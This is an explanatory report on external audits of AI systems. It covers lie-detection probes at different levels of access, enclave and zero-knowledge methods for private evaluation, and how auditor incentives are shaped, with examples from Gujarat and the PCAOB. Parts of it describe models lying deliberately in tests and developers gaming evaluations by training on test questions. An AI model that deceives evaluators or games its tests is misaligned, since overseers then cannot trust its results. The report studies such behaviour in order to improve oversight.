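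Trading data for access to hidden layers does not work for every model. The table compares auditors that had plenty of data but could not see any hidden layers with one that had very little data but could see a single hidden layer.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, text, probabilities and one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
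| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 |

For Llama and Qwen, thirty times as much data did not make up for an auditor's lack of access to a hidden layer. For Gemma, the auditors with and without that access did about equally well. For Mistral, the extra data did make up for the lack of access, but only when the auditor could see word probabilities, which can themselves reveal a model's size. An auditor that could read only the text did worse than the one with a hidden layer on all four models. A law that set one level of access for every lie-detection audit would require too much access from some developers and too little from others.

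Computing power was the easiest resource to supply. Running the main set of transcripts through the four models to record their hidden layers took 2.4 hours of processor time in total, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as the best probe in almost every case. This helps small audit firms compete. Pellworth could afford the computing, but it would need the developer's cooperation to see the hidden layer and a supply of replies it already knew to be lies.

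The experiments cover only part of what auditors do. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks had only five inputs and three hidden layers and learned from artificial data, whereas a hiring model processes whole job applications. The language models were realistic in size, but the transcripts came from a benchmark. The probes also could not adapt each question to earlier answers, as a human auditor would.

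All the scores are lower bounds, because a better method might get more out of the same resources. The study can therefore show that limited access is enough for a certain accuracy, but not that it is too little. This gives fairly good support to a developer who says that outsiders can measure a fairness gap from a model's answers, at least for simple models. An auditor who demands access to hidden layers to detect lies has to accept that someone may find a method that works on text alone.

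### Supervised access

When an audit needs to look inside a model, the simplest safeguard is to leave the model on the developer's computers and control what the auditor can do with it. Researchers call this structured access. Suppose Pellworth wants to study the activations in Larkfield's model. Larkfield gives it a mock model, which accepts the same inputs and returns the same kinds of output but contains nothing from the real model. Pellworth uses the mock to write its test program. Larkfield reads the program to check that it will not reveal the weights, runs it on the real model and returns only the results both sides agreed on.

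The nonprofit OpenMined has developed PySyft, software for arrangements of this kind, since 2017. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* mentions earlier pilots and partnerships with Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Reddit, which exposed practical problems that academic research had largely ignored. For example, two organisations may update their software at different times, and neither wants to open a new hole in its firewall.

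In a secure room, the auditor works on the developer's premises, and staff rather than software check what leaves. METR's investigation at OpenAI, which involved six days on site and roughly $400,000 worth of free model use, suggests how much this can cost. A bias test on a small model would be much cheaper, but someone at Larkfield would still have to read Pellworth's code or sit with its staff.

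Supervised access works with any kind of test and needs no new technology. But a developer who reads the test program or watches the auditor work learns what is in the test.

### Why auditors need secrets too

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this weakness undermines audits and that most proposals for private auditing ignore it. By their definition, a privacy problem exists when the evaluator needs some of the information the developer wants to hide, such as the model's weights. The problem is mutual when the developer also needs some of the information the evaluator wants to hide, such as its test questions.

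A developer needs to know something about the test because it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling secrets safely. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator, but the developer would then see the questions.

The test questions need protection because a model that has trained on them can get a high score without being capable or safe. Developers may include the questions by accident, since they train models on enormous amounts of text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those that test whether a model can help build a weapon.

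A developer that knows the test method can also game the test without seeing the questions. If Larkfield knows that Pellworth will submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name, it can make the model ignore names and leave every other source of bias in place. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected when they were undergoing an official emissions test and cut their emissions only during the test. An AI developer would not need a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and it controls the system.

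Most outside evaluators send their questions through the developer's own interface. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep their data, but an evaluator cannot check whether they keep that promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues write that evaluators who depend on voluntary agreements have little power to demand better terms. They also warn that a badly drafted law could give evaluators too much power and endanger the security of the models.

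One objection is that secrecy would protect bad evaluators, because neither the developer nor the public could find their mistakes. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body check evaluators' work, with more openness for less sensitive tests. Another objection is that developers know their models best and can help evaluators test them. After an early outside evaluation, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the evaluators find more if they had known more about the evaluators' approach. Bucknall and colleagues propose that developers share more information about the model, which gives evaluators much of the same help without revealing the test. Evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay independent.

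The argument is strongest for tests that an evaluator wants to reuse. For a single audit, Pellworth could write new questions that Larkfield would see too late to prepare for. But good questions are expensive, and a large audit firm can replace them more easily than a six-person firm can, so a way to hide the test would help small firms compete. The argument is weaker for an audit's criteria. If a law limits the difference between men's and women's scores, Larkfield is entitled to know the limit, and only the sample of applications needs to be secret.

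### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs a computation while hiding its contents from the machine's operator. The chip creates a temporary key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so anyone who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

The enclave also proves which software it is running, because encryption alone would not stop a program inside it from sending the auditor's questions to the developer. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages in a way that nobody else can forge. As each layer of software loads, the enclave calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The enclave sends the signed list of hashes to both the auditor and the developer,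 a step called attestation. If the source code is public, the auditor can build the same software, calculate the hashes and compare them with the list. It sends its questions only if all the hashes match.

In 2024 OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019 whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five rows of a public dataset of biology questions. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on and approving the computation.

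*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that the researcher running the test could still see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. This was harmless in the trial because the material was public, but it would be a problem with a commercial model and a secret test.

Google DeepMind went further with one of its own commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the result on August 27. In one test, AVERI, a nonprofit that researches AI auditing, used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to see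 whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

The companies and evaluators first checked the enclave's attestation. Google then sent the weights to the enclave over an encrypted connection, and the evaluator sent its prompts. The enclave could run the code only after both sides had approved it. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and the evaluators never saw the weights.

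A developer's code for running its model can also be a trade secret, but an evaluator cannot approve code it isn't allowed to read. PySyft lets the developer black out the sensitive lines. A program then checks that those lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The check shows that the hidden code cannot leak the evaluator's questions, without revealing what the code does. An evaluator can hide parts of its own method in the same way.

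This did not fully work in the pilot. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only public functions would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint, because each build includes a private signing key. The evaluators relied on Google's own service to verify the attestation.

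An enclave is safe only if the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider do not collude against its users. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. An evaluator who suspected that Google wanted its questions would have been better protected on another company's cloud, and the 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's. Every organisation behind *Double Blind Evals* took part in the pilot, so a failed attempt by independent security researchers to steal the prompts would be better evidence of security than the paper, especially since researchers have found ways to extract secrets from earlier enclaves.

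The pilot also did not test one of the largest models. Google has not published the number of parameters in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but the model ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which suggests it has fewer than 100 billion. The largest models need many processors, whose connections would also need encryption, and an attacker might learn something about the model from the timing of the messages between processors.

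Machine time was probably a small part of the pilot's cost. *Double Blind Evals* does not give the pilot's price, running time or model scores, but it cites an estimate by NVIDIA, which makes the processor, that the enclave slows computation by less than 5 percent. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is the human work of legal agreements and code review. They want to automate most of it, so that checking an enclave becomes as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. Until then, the fixed cost of this work will fall most heavily on small developers such as Larkfield.

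Enclaves could make it easier for new audit firms to enter the market. Pellworth would never hold a client's weights, so it would not need to guard them, and it would learn less that it could carry to the next client. Donors such as Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, have provided much of the money to develop the software, and their grants subsidise audits for anyone who uses it. A government could provide a similar subsidy by opening a shared secure facility.

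NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards, which might shorten the negotiations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious approach, building special devices into the hardware that trains models. These devices could prove that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training, while keeping the model and the tests secret.

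### Zero-knowledge proofs

An enclave requires both sides to trust a chip manufacturer, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that such a proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Larkfield could use one to prove that its model gives men and women equal average scores on a certain set of applications, and Pellworth would learn nothing more about the weights.

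*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system that works in two stages. In the first, the developer publishes hashes of its training data, which commit it to those data without revealing them. It then uses public random numbers to set the order in which the model will learn from the examples. During training, it produces proofs that it calculated each update correctly. After training, it publishes these proofs with a hash of the finished weights, so anyone can check that the weights came from the committed data without seeing either.

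In the second stage, an auditor sends the developer a program that checks, for example, whether a certain copyrighted photograph is in the training data or whether a social media company's model is suppressing certain posts. The developer runs the program on its data and weights, then publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly on the material it had committed to. The developer cannot swap in a cleaner dataset, because the hashes would no longer match.

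Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the system on a small recommender and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters. Proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds. An audit cost as little as $10 for the recommender and $108 for the image classifier. They estimated that another cryptographic method, in which several parties compute jointly on hidden data, could cost $450,000 in network fees alone for one small image model.

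These proofs are most practical for small developers with small models. Larkfield might be able to afford them for a simple scoring model, although it would have to retrain the model under the protocol and get help from a cryptographer. Pellworth could check the proofs on an ordinary laptop. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 20,000 times the size of MobileNet v2 and is trained on trillions of words, so a frontier developer cannot yet prove such a model's whole training this way.

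Later work has concentrated on tasks that need less computation. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists systems for language models, including zkLLM and zkGPT, that prove a model computed an answer correctly, rather than how it was trained. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes similar proofs for other stages of development, such as preparing the data.

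ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, which a frontier developer would want to hide. It also cannot detect tampering that happened before the developer committed to the data. If past employers favoured men, Larkfield could prove that it trained honestly on their biased decisions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* warns more generally that cryptographic certificates for models can rest on assumptions that fail in practice.

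Bucknall and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge audits expose the test, because the developer has to run the auditor's program itself. Larkfield commits to its weights before it sees Pellworth's question, so it cannot adjust the model to get a better answer. But it could train next year's model on the question, so Pellworth would need a new question for every audit. Among these methods, only the enclave hides a test well enough for the auditor to reuse it.

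### What a perfect test would leave open

Even if one of these methods worked flawlessly, an auditor would know that a particular model had produced a particular result, but not that customers were using that model. Developers have a reason to give customers a different version, because the one that does best in an audit may not be the most useful.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. The number helps only if someone can check that the deployed model is the version it identifies. An enclave could record a hash of the weights it tested, but a customer who uses the model over the internet cannot calculate the hash of the deployed weights. To let customers check, the developer would have to run its public service in enclaves too, or attach a proof to each answer. Even identical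 weights would not guarantee identical behaviour, because developers surround their models with filters, hidden instructions and other software that they can change at any time. A legal duty to declare which version is in use, with penalties for lying, would be cheaper than these technical checks and could also cover the surrounding software.

A test that is almost perfect on familiar cases can also fail on new ones. Goyal and colleagues tried their lie detectors on kinds of lies that were not in the training examples. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one case, a user announced a harmful purpose and the model deliberately chose a wrong answer to a question about dangerous technology. With full access, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on these lies, no better than chance. With only the text and the word probabilities, they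 scored slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.56. Deeper access had apparently helped the detectors learn the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

An enclave would have certified the 0.99 just as it would any other result. The same problem could arise at Larkfield if men and women had equal average scores but the model marked down women who had taken a career break. A developer that helps choose the question, as HireVue did with its narrow audit, can get a favorable result without cheating. Someone outside the company therefore needs the power to decide what to test, and to add tests when the first results look suspicious.

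Many audit questions concern the company rather than its model. Calder's auditor in Illinois, for example, will have to read test records and minutes on the company's premises. An enclave could search documents for agreed words, but it would take a person to notice that a meeting had no minutes and ask an engineer why. A search in an enclave also could not have shown why OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the June alert. Auditors of frontier developers will still need people on site, which puts trade secrets at risk even if those people never access the weights.

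## An experiment in Gujarat on who pays the auditor

An auditor still wants to be hired again, even if the model is hidden from it. Illinois and the EU's Digital Services Act both let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, and California does not count reasonable pay from a client as a conflict of interest. Some of the strongest evidence that this arrangement distorts audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed how some factories got their auditors, left the rest under the old rules, and compared the auditors' pollution readings with independent ones.

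### How the market rewarded false readings

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The plant hired the auditor and paid the fee.

Gujarat's formal safeguards were stricter than those in Illinois. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certificate for submitting a false report.

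Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, roughly $480 at the time, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At such prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. Plants wanted clean reports at a low price, and auditors who made up the numbers could offer both. A reputation for leniency brought in more clients. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

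### The new rules

The researchers designed the experiment with the regulator. It covered the 2009 and 2010 audits of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The researchers had raised the money for the study, though Raji and colleagues describe it as government money. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

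In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same. Late that year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning their auditors.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

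Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. When engineers checked, they found that 59 percent did. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, which are low enough to comply but not unusually low.

| Share of particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors | Repeat checks |
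|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new ones. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

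About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at both groups of plants. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and these varied so much that 0.21 standard deviations of one common measure of organic waste in water is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network all four researchers belong to, reports an overall reduction of 28 percent.

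The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on false reports. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's practice of reserving severe penalties mostly for extreme pollution. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time, so plants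 slightly over the limit risked little if an auditor reported their pollution accurately.

### Which part did the work

The experiment measured only the combined effect of random assignment, the pooled fee, the repeat checks and the bonus, because every plant under the new rules got all four. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately.

They do offer some weaker evidence. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too.

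Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or return some of it to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. This reasoning is plausible, and it implies that a law that adopts only pooled payment cannot be expected to cut false reports by 80 percent.

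A study from Italy gives better evidence on the effect of assignment alone. Italian mayors used to appoint the auditors of their own towns' finances, and in 2011 the country began to assign them at random. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that switched at different times and finds that random assignment led to larger budget surpluses and faster debt repayment. The gains were greatest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor. They also grew with the auditor's expertise, so random assignment may help less if the new auditors are more independent but less expert than those they replace.

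### Adoption in India

The regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the experiment. The changes were random assignment, a predetermined fee and repeat checks by academic auditors; 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed price for their audits, which research money covered during the experiment. J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since then, which would be useful because the researchers warned that checkers and auditors might eventually collude.

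India's national government has since adopted part of the idea. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. The rules require random assignment after excluding auditors with conflicts of interest, but they leave fees to later guidelines and do not require repeat checks of a random sample. An auditor's tasks also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company itself), which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, criticises gaps in transparency and in how the rules divide authority.

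### Repeating an AI audit

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors in all third-party audit markets have poor incentives to tell the truth. Raji and colleagues cite similar evidence from car inspections, where drivers tend to avoid testing stations that fail their vehicles. AI auditors have the same poor incentives, and a strict one can lose its client, as FTI did when X replaced it after a critical audit. It is harder to say whether Gujarat's remedy would work for AI, because pollution audits had several features that many AI audits lack.

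The most important is that someone else could cheaply measure the same thing again. Pollution is so easy to measure that many plants in Gujarat now have devices that send live readings. Some AI audits are almost as easy to repeat. If Pellworth reports that Larkfield's hiring model scores men and women equally, a second auditor can run another sample of applications through a stored copy of the model. This check could be fairer than one at a factory, because the copy stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day.

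METR's estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic is different because it is a judgement about ambiguous evidence. A second team would need the same access and might honestly reach another answer. A bonus for matching the second team would reward auditors for guessing what other experts will think, and might penalize an auditor who noticed something unusual.

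Repeating a frontier audit would also cost far more than repeating a plant audit in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of their reform at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even an audit at their lowest level of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Repeating one in five would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost of an audit. A regulator could save money by repeating only selected tests and reviewing the auditor's working papers for the rest, if the law lets the auditor keep those papers.

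### A lottery with few auditors

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 certified firms audited the plants, and any of them could do the standard tests. A similar lottery might work for hiring software if enough firms like Pellworth entered the market. It could even help small firms get work without a famous name or a sales department, because the researchers in Gujarat assigned audits in proportion to the number of certified teams each firm had. But a fixed fee also removes much of the reward for inventing a cheaper test, the kind of invention Hadfield and Clark hoped competition between regulators would encourage.

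The few specialised evaluators of frontier AI have different expertise, so a lottery could assign a biosecurity team to judge defences against hackers. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise. A regulator could draw lots among the firms qualified for a particular audit, but with only two or three candidates, the developer could still guess whom it would need to please. Conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further, because many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies that need auditing, as Brundage and colleagues note.

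An auditor also needs time to understand a complicated company. Raji and colleagues describe a trade-off in which auditors become more expert but also more lenient the longer they work with a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive. For a company like Calder, a term of several years seems sensible, as long as Calder cannot shorten it.

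### How a lottery spreads secrets

Calder's training methods would be much more useful to its rivals than a factory's pollution readings are to other factories. Suppose a lottery assigns each frontier developer one of five qualified audit firms every year. After five years, an average of 3.4 of the five firms would have seen Calder's secrets. Calder would have a one in five chance of sharing an auditor with its closest rival in any given year, and about a two in three chance of sharing one at least once in the five years. If the lottery were held once for a five-year term, only one firm would learn Calder's secrets, and the chance of sharing that firm with the rival would be one in five for the whole term.

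Longer terms therefore protect secrets as well as expertise. The regulator could also exclude firms that already audit a close competitor, but with five firms and several developers it would soon run out of candidates. Calder could no longer choose the auditor with the best security, so every firm in the pool would need to meet a high security standard before the draw. That would make it more expensive for firms like Pellworth to enter.

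*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes that a group of auditors whom the developer did not select get access to a model before its full release. A group whose members have different interests is harder to capture than a single auditor, but using a group means that several organisations learn about an unreleased product.

### Paying from a pool

Pooled payment does not require a lottery, because a fund can pay an auditor whom a regulator has chosen for its expertise, and keep that auditor for years. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. Brundage and colleagues want audits at their two highest levels of assurance to be funded by someone other than the auditee, and called for progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026.

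Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the most detailed plan in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Leading developers would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, $10 million would buy at least 16 audits at the lowest level.

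Basing contributions on spending would avoid the weakness of the revenue threshold in Illinois. But a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending, so total spending on training would be a fairer measure. A fixed price for everyone, as in Gujarat today, is harder on small companies. If sellers of hiring software paid into a pool according to their revenue, the larger sellers would subsidise Larkfield's audit.

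The fund could have a conflict of interest too. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the first money, and an independent nonprofit to run the fund. If contributions stayed voluntary, developers who disliked the assessors could threaten to leave, and assessors who earned most of their income from the fund would know that income was at risk. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the oversight of financial auditors in the United States, would remove that threat.

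Even an honest report changes little unless someone acts on it. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the regulator received the auditors' reports and could cut off the plants' electricity. Officials in Illinois will have a redacted report and much weaker penalties.

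## Company accounts in the United States: a levy, sealed findings and four large firms

American companies that sell shares to the public choose and pay their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Congress responded to this audit failure with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect those auditors. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI would do a similar job.

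### Private auditors and their inspectors

Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Auditors must change the partner in charge every five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely.

The board is a private nonprofit under the control of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Under the U.S. Code, it must annually inspect every firm that regularly audits more than 100 public companies, and must inspect smaller firms at least once every three years. The board reviews some of each firm's audits and evaluates how the firm controls the quality of its work. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures*, inspectors have no direct access to the audited company's managers or books.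 They read the auditor's working papers and judge whether the auditor did enough to support its opinion.

A similar inspector for AI audits would seldom need a developer's most valuable secrets. To check an audit of Calder, the invented frontier developer, the inspector would need the auditor's notes but not the model's weights. This works only if the auditor has kept notes. American accounting firms must keep their audit papers for seven years, but Illinois lets Calder restrict what its auditor writes down and takes away.

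The board reported that in 39 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The figure for the Big Four was 20 percent. The board often picks risky audits, so these figures probably overstate how common the problem is.

Inspections also appear to make auditors stricter. Some foreign governments used to keep the board's inspectors out, and *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The first group more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Governments decided whether to block inspections, so the difference is unlikely to come from bad auditors avoiding them, though the countries may have differed in other ways. Congress has since given foreign governments a strong reason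 to cooperate. If the board can't fully inspect a company's auditor for two years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the company's shares.

### The board in late 2026

The board still operates, but with less money and new leaders. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the provision was removed under the Senate's budget rules. The chair, Erica Williams, left that July. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports that the board completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before Williams left, and only five in the rest of the year.

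The SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis chair of the PCAOB in January 2026. In *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*, the law firm Gunderson Dettmer describes him as a 40-year veteran of EY and expects priorities friendlier to the industry. In June the board proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard in November, and the standard takes effect on December 15.

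The board's budget fell by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million in 2026. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the board expected to cut its staff from 864 to 817. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still accept (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC is forming its own team to pursue bad auditors. Logothetis told a conference in June that the board could become obsolete if it did not evolve.

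Logothetis may be a demanding chair, since someone who spent four decades at EY knows where auditors cut corners. But the SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, so a change of government can quickly change how strictly the board polices auditors. An AI board on this model would have the same weakness.

### Findings that stay sealed

Accountants have a professional duty to keep clients' information confidential, with a few exceptions such as subpoenas and reviews of their work. Documents that the board prepares or receives for an inspection are also confidential. Members of the public can't get them under the Freedom of Information Act, and people suing an auditor can't demand them in court. The SEC may see them, and the board may share them with certain other authorities, who must also keep them secret.

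In the public part of each inspection report, the board describes audits with serious deficiencies but identifies the audited companies only by letters, such as "Issuer A". Criticisms of the audit firm's quality controls stay sealed if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months to the board's satisfaction. Suppose a similar board for AI inspected Pellworth, the invented six-person audit firm, and found that nobody checked its test software for errors. If Pellworth introduced a proper check within a year, its clients and competitors would never hear of the criticism.

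The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix problems, and the board has carried it out even against the largest firms. In October 2011 it published criticisms of Deloitte from a 2008 report, after concluding that the firm had not done enough to address them. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains that the board spends considerable time checking whether the largest firms have made enough progress.

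The Center for Audit Quality (2009), which represents the audit profession, argued in a court brief that Congress wanted a "constructive dialogue" between the board and audit firms and saw confidentiality as critical to it. An audit firm will probably discuss its weaknesses more openly if the discussion can't become evidence against it. But confidentiality also keeps directors choosing an auditor, and investors relying on one, from learning about problems the board already knows about. In Deloitte's case they had to wait more than three years. A shorter confidentiality period would suit AI, because a developer may release several models in a year, and customers could be relying on poor audits of all of them before the board published anything.

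Courts have disagreed about how far the secrecy extends. WilmerHale's *Court Considers Sarbanes-Oxley Act Privilege for PCAOB Inspections* describes a case against the telephone company Sprint Nextel, in which the court protected documents that KPMG had prepared for an inspection. In another case, summarised by Hamilton (2010), a judge held that the protection covers only material prepared specifically for the board, and ordered an auditor to hand over its other documents on the disputed transactions. This narrower rule seems a good one for AI audits, because it would let an auditor write frankly to its inspector without letting anyone hide an ordinary test record by showing it to the inspector first.

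### How KPMG got the inspection lists

Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained the board's confidential lists of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect. The firm had done badly in earlier inspections and had begun hiring the board's staff. One inspector copied confidential files before joining KPMG in 2015, then told senior partners which audits the board had chosen that year. Another inspector joined soon afterwards and got information about the 2016 and 2017 inspections from a former colleague at the board who hoped for a job at KPMG. In 2016, KPMG staff used the list to review and improve the working papers of selected audits before the inspectors arrived.

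The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner heard about the latest list and reported it. KPMG alerted the regulators and dismissed those involved. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the lists and over employees who had cheated on training exams. That year a jury convicted a former KPMG partner and the former board employee of wire fraud. In 2022 the federal appeals court for New York ruled in an unrelated case that a government agency's confidential regulatory plans were not "property" under the fraud laws. That ruling undermined the legal basis for the two convictions.

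These secrets belonged to the inspector, not to a company under audit. The leak did the same kind of damage as giving an AI developer the test questions in advance, because the inspectors would have seen papers that KPMG had prepared specially for them. It happened despite one of the strictest secrecy rules in American regulation. The people who leaked the lists had needed them for their work, and KPMG could offer them better-paid jobs.

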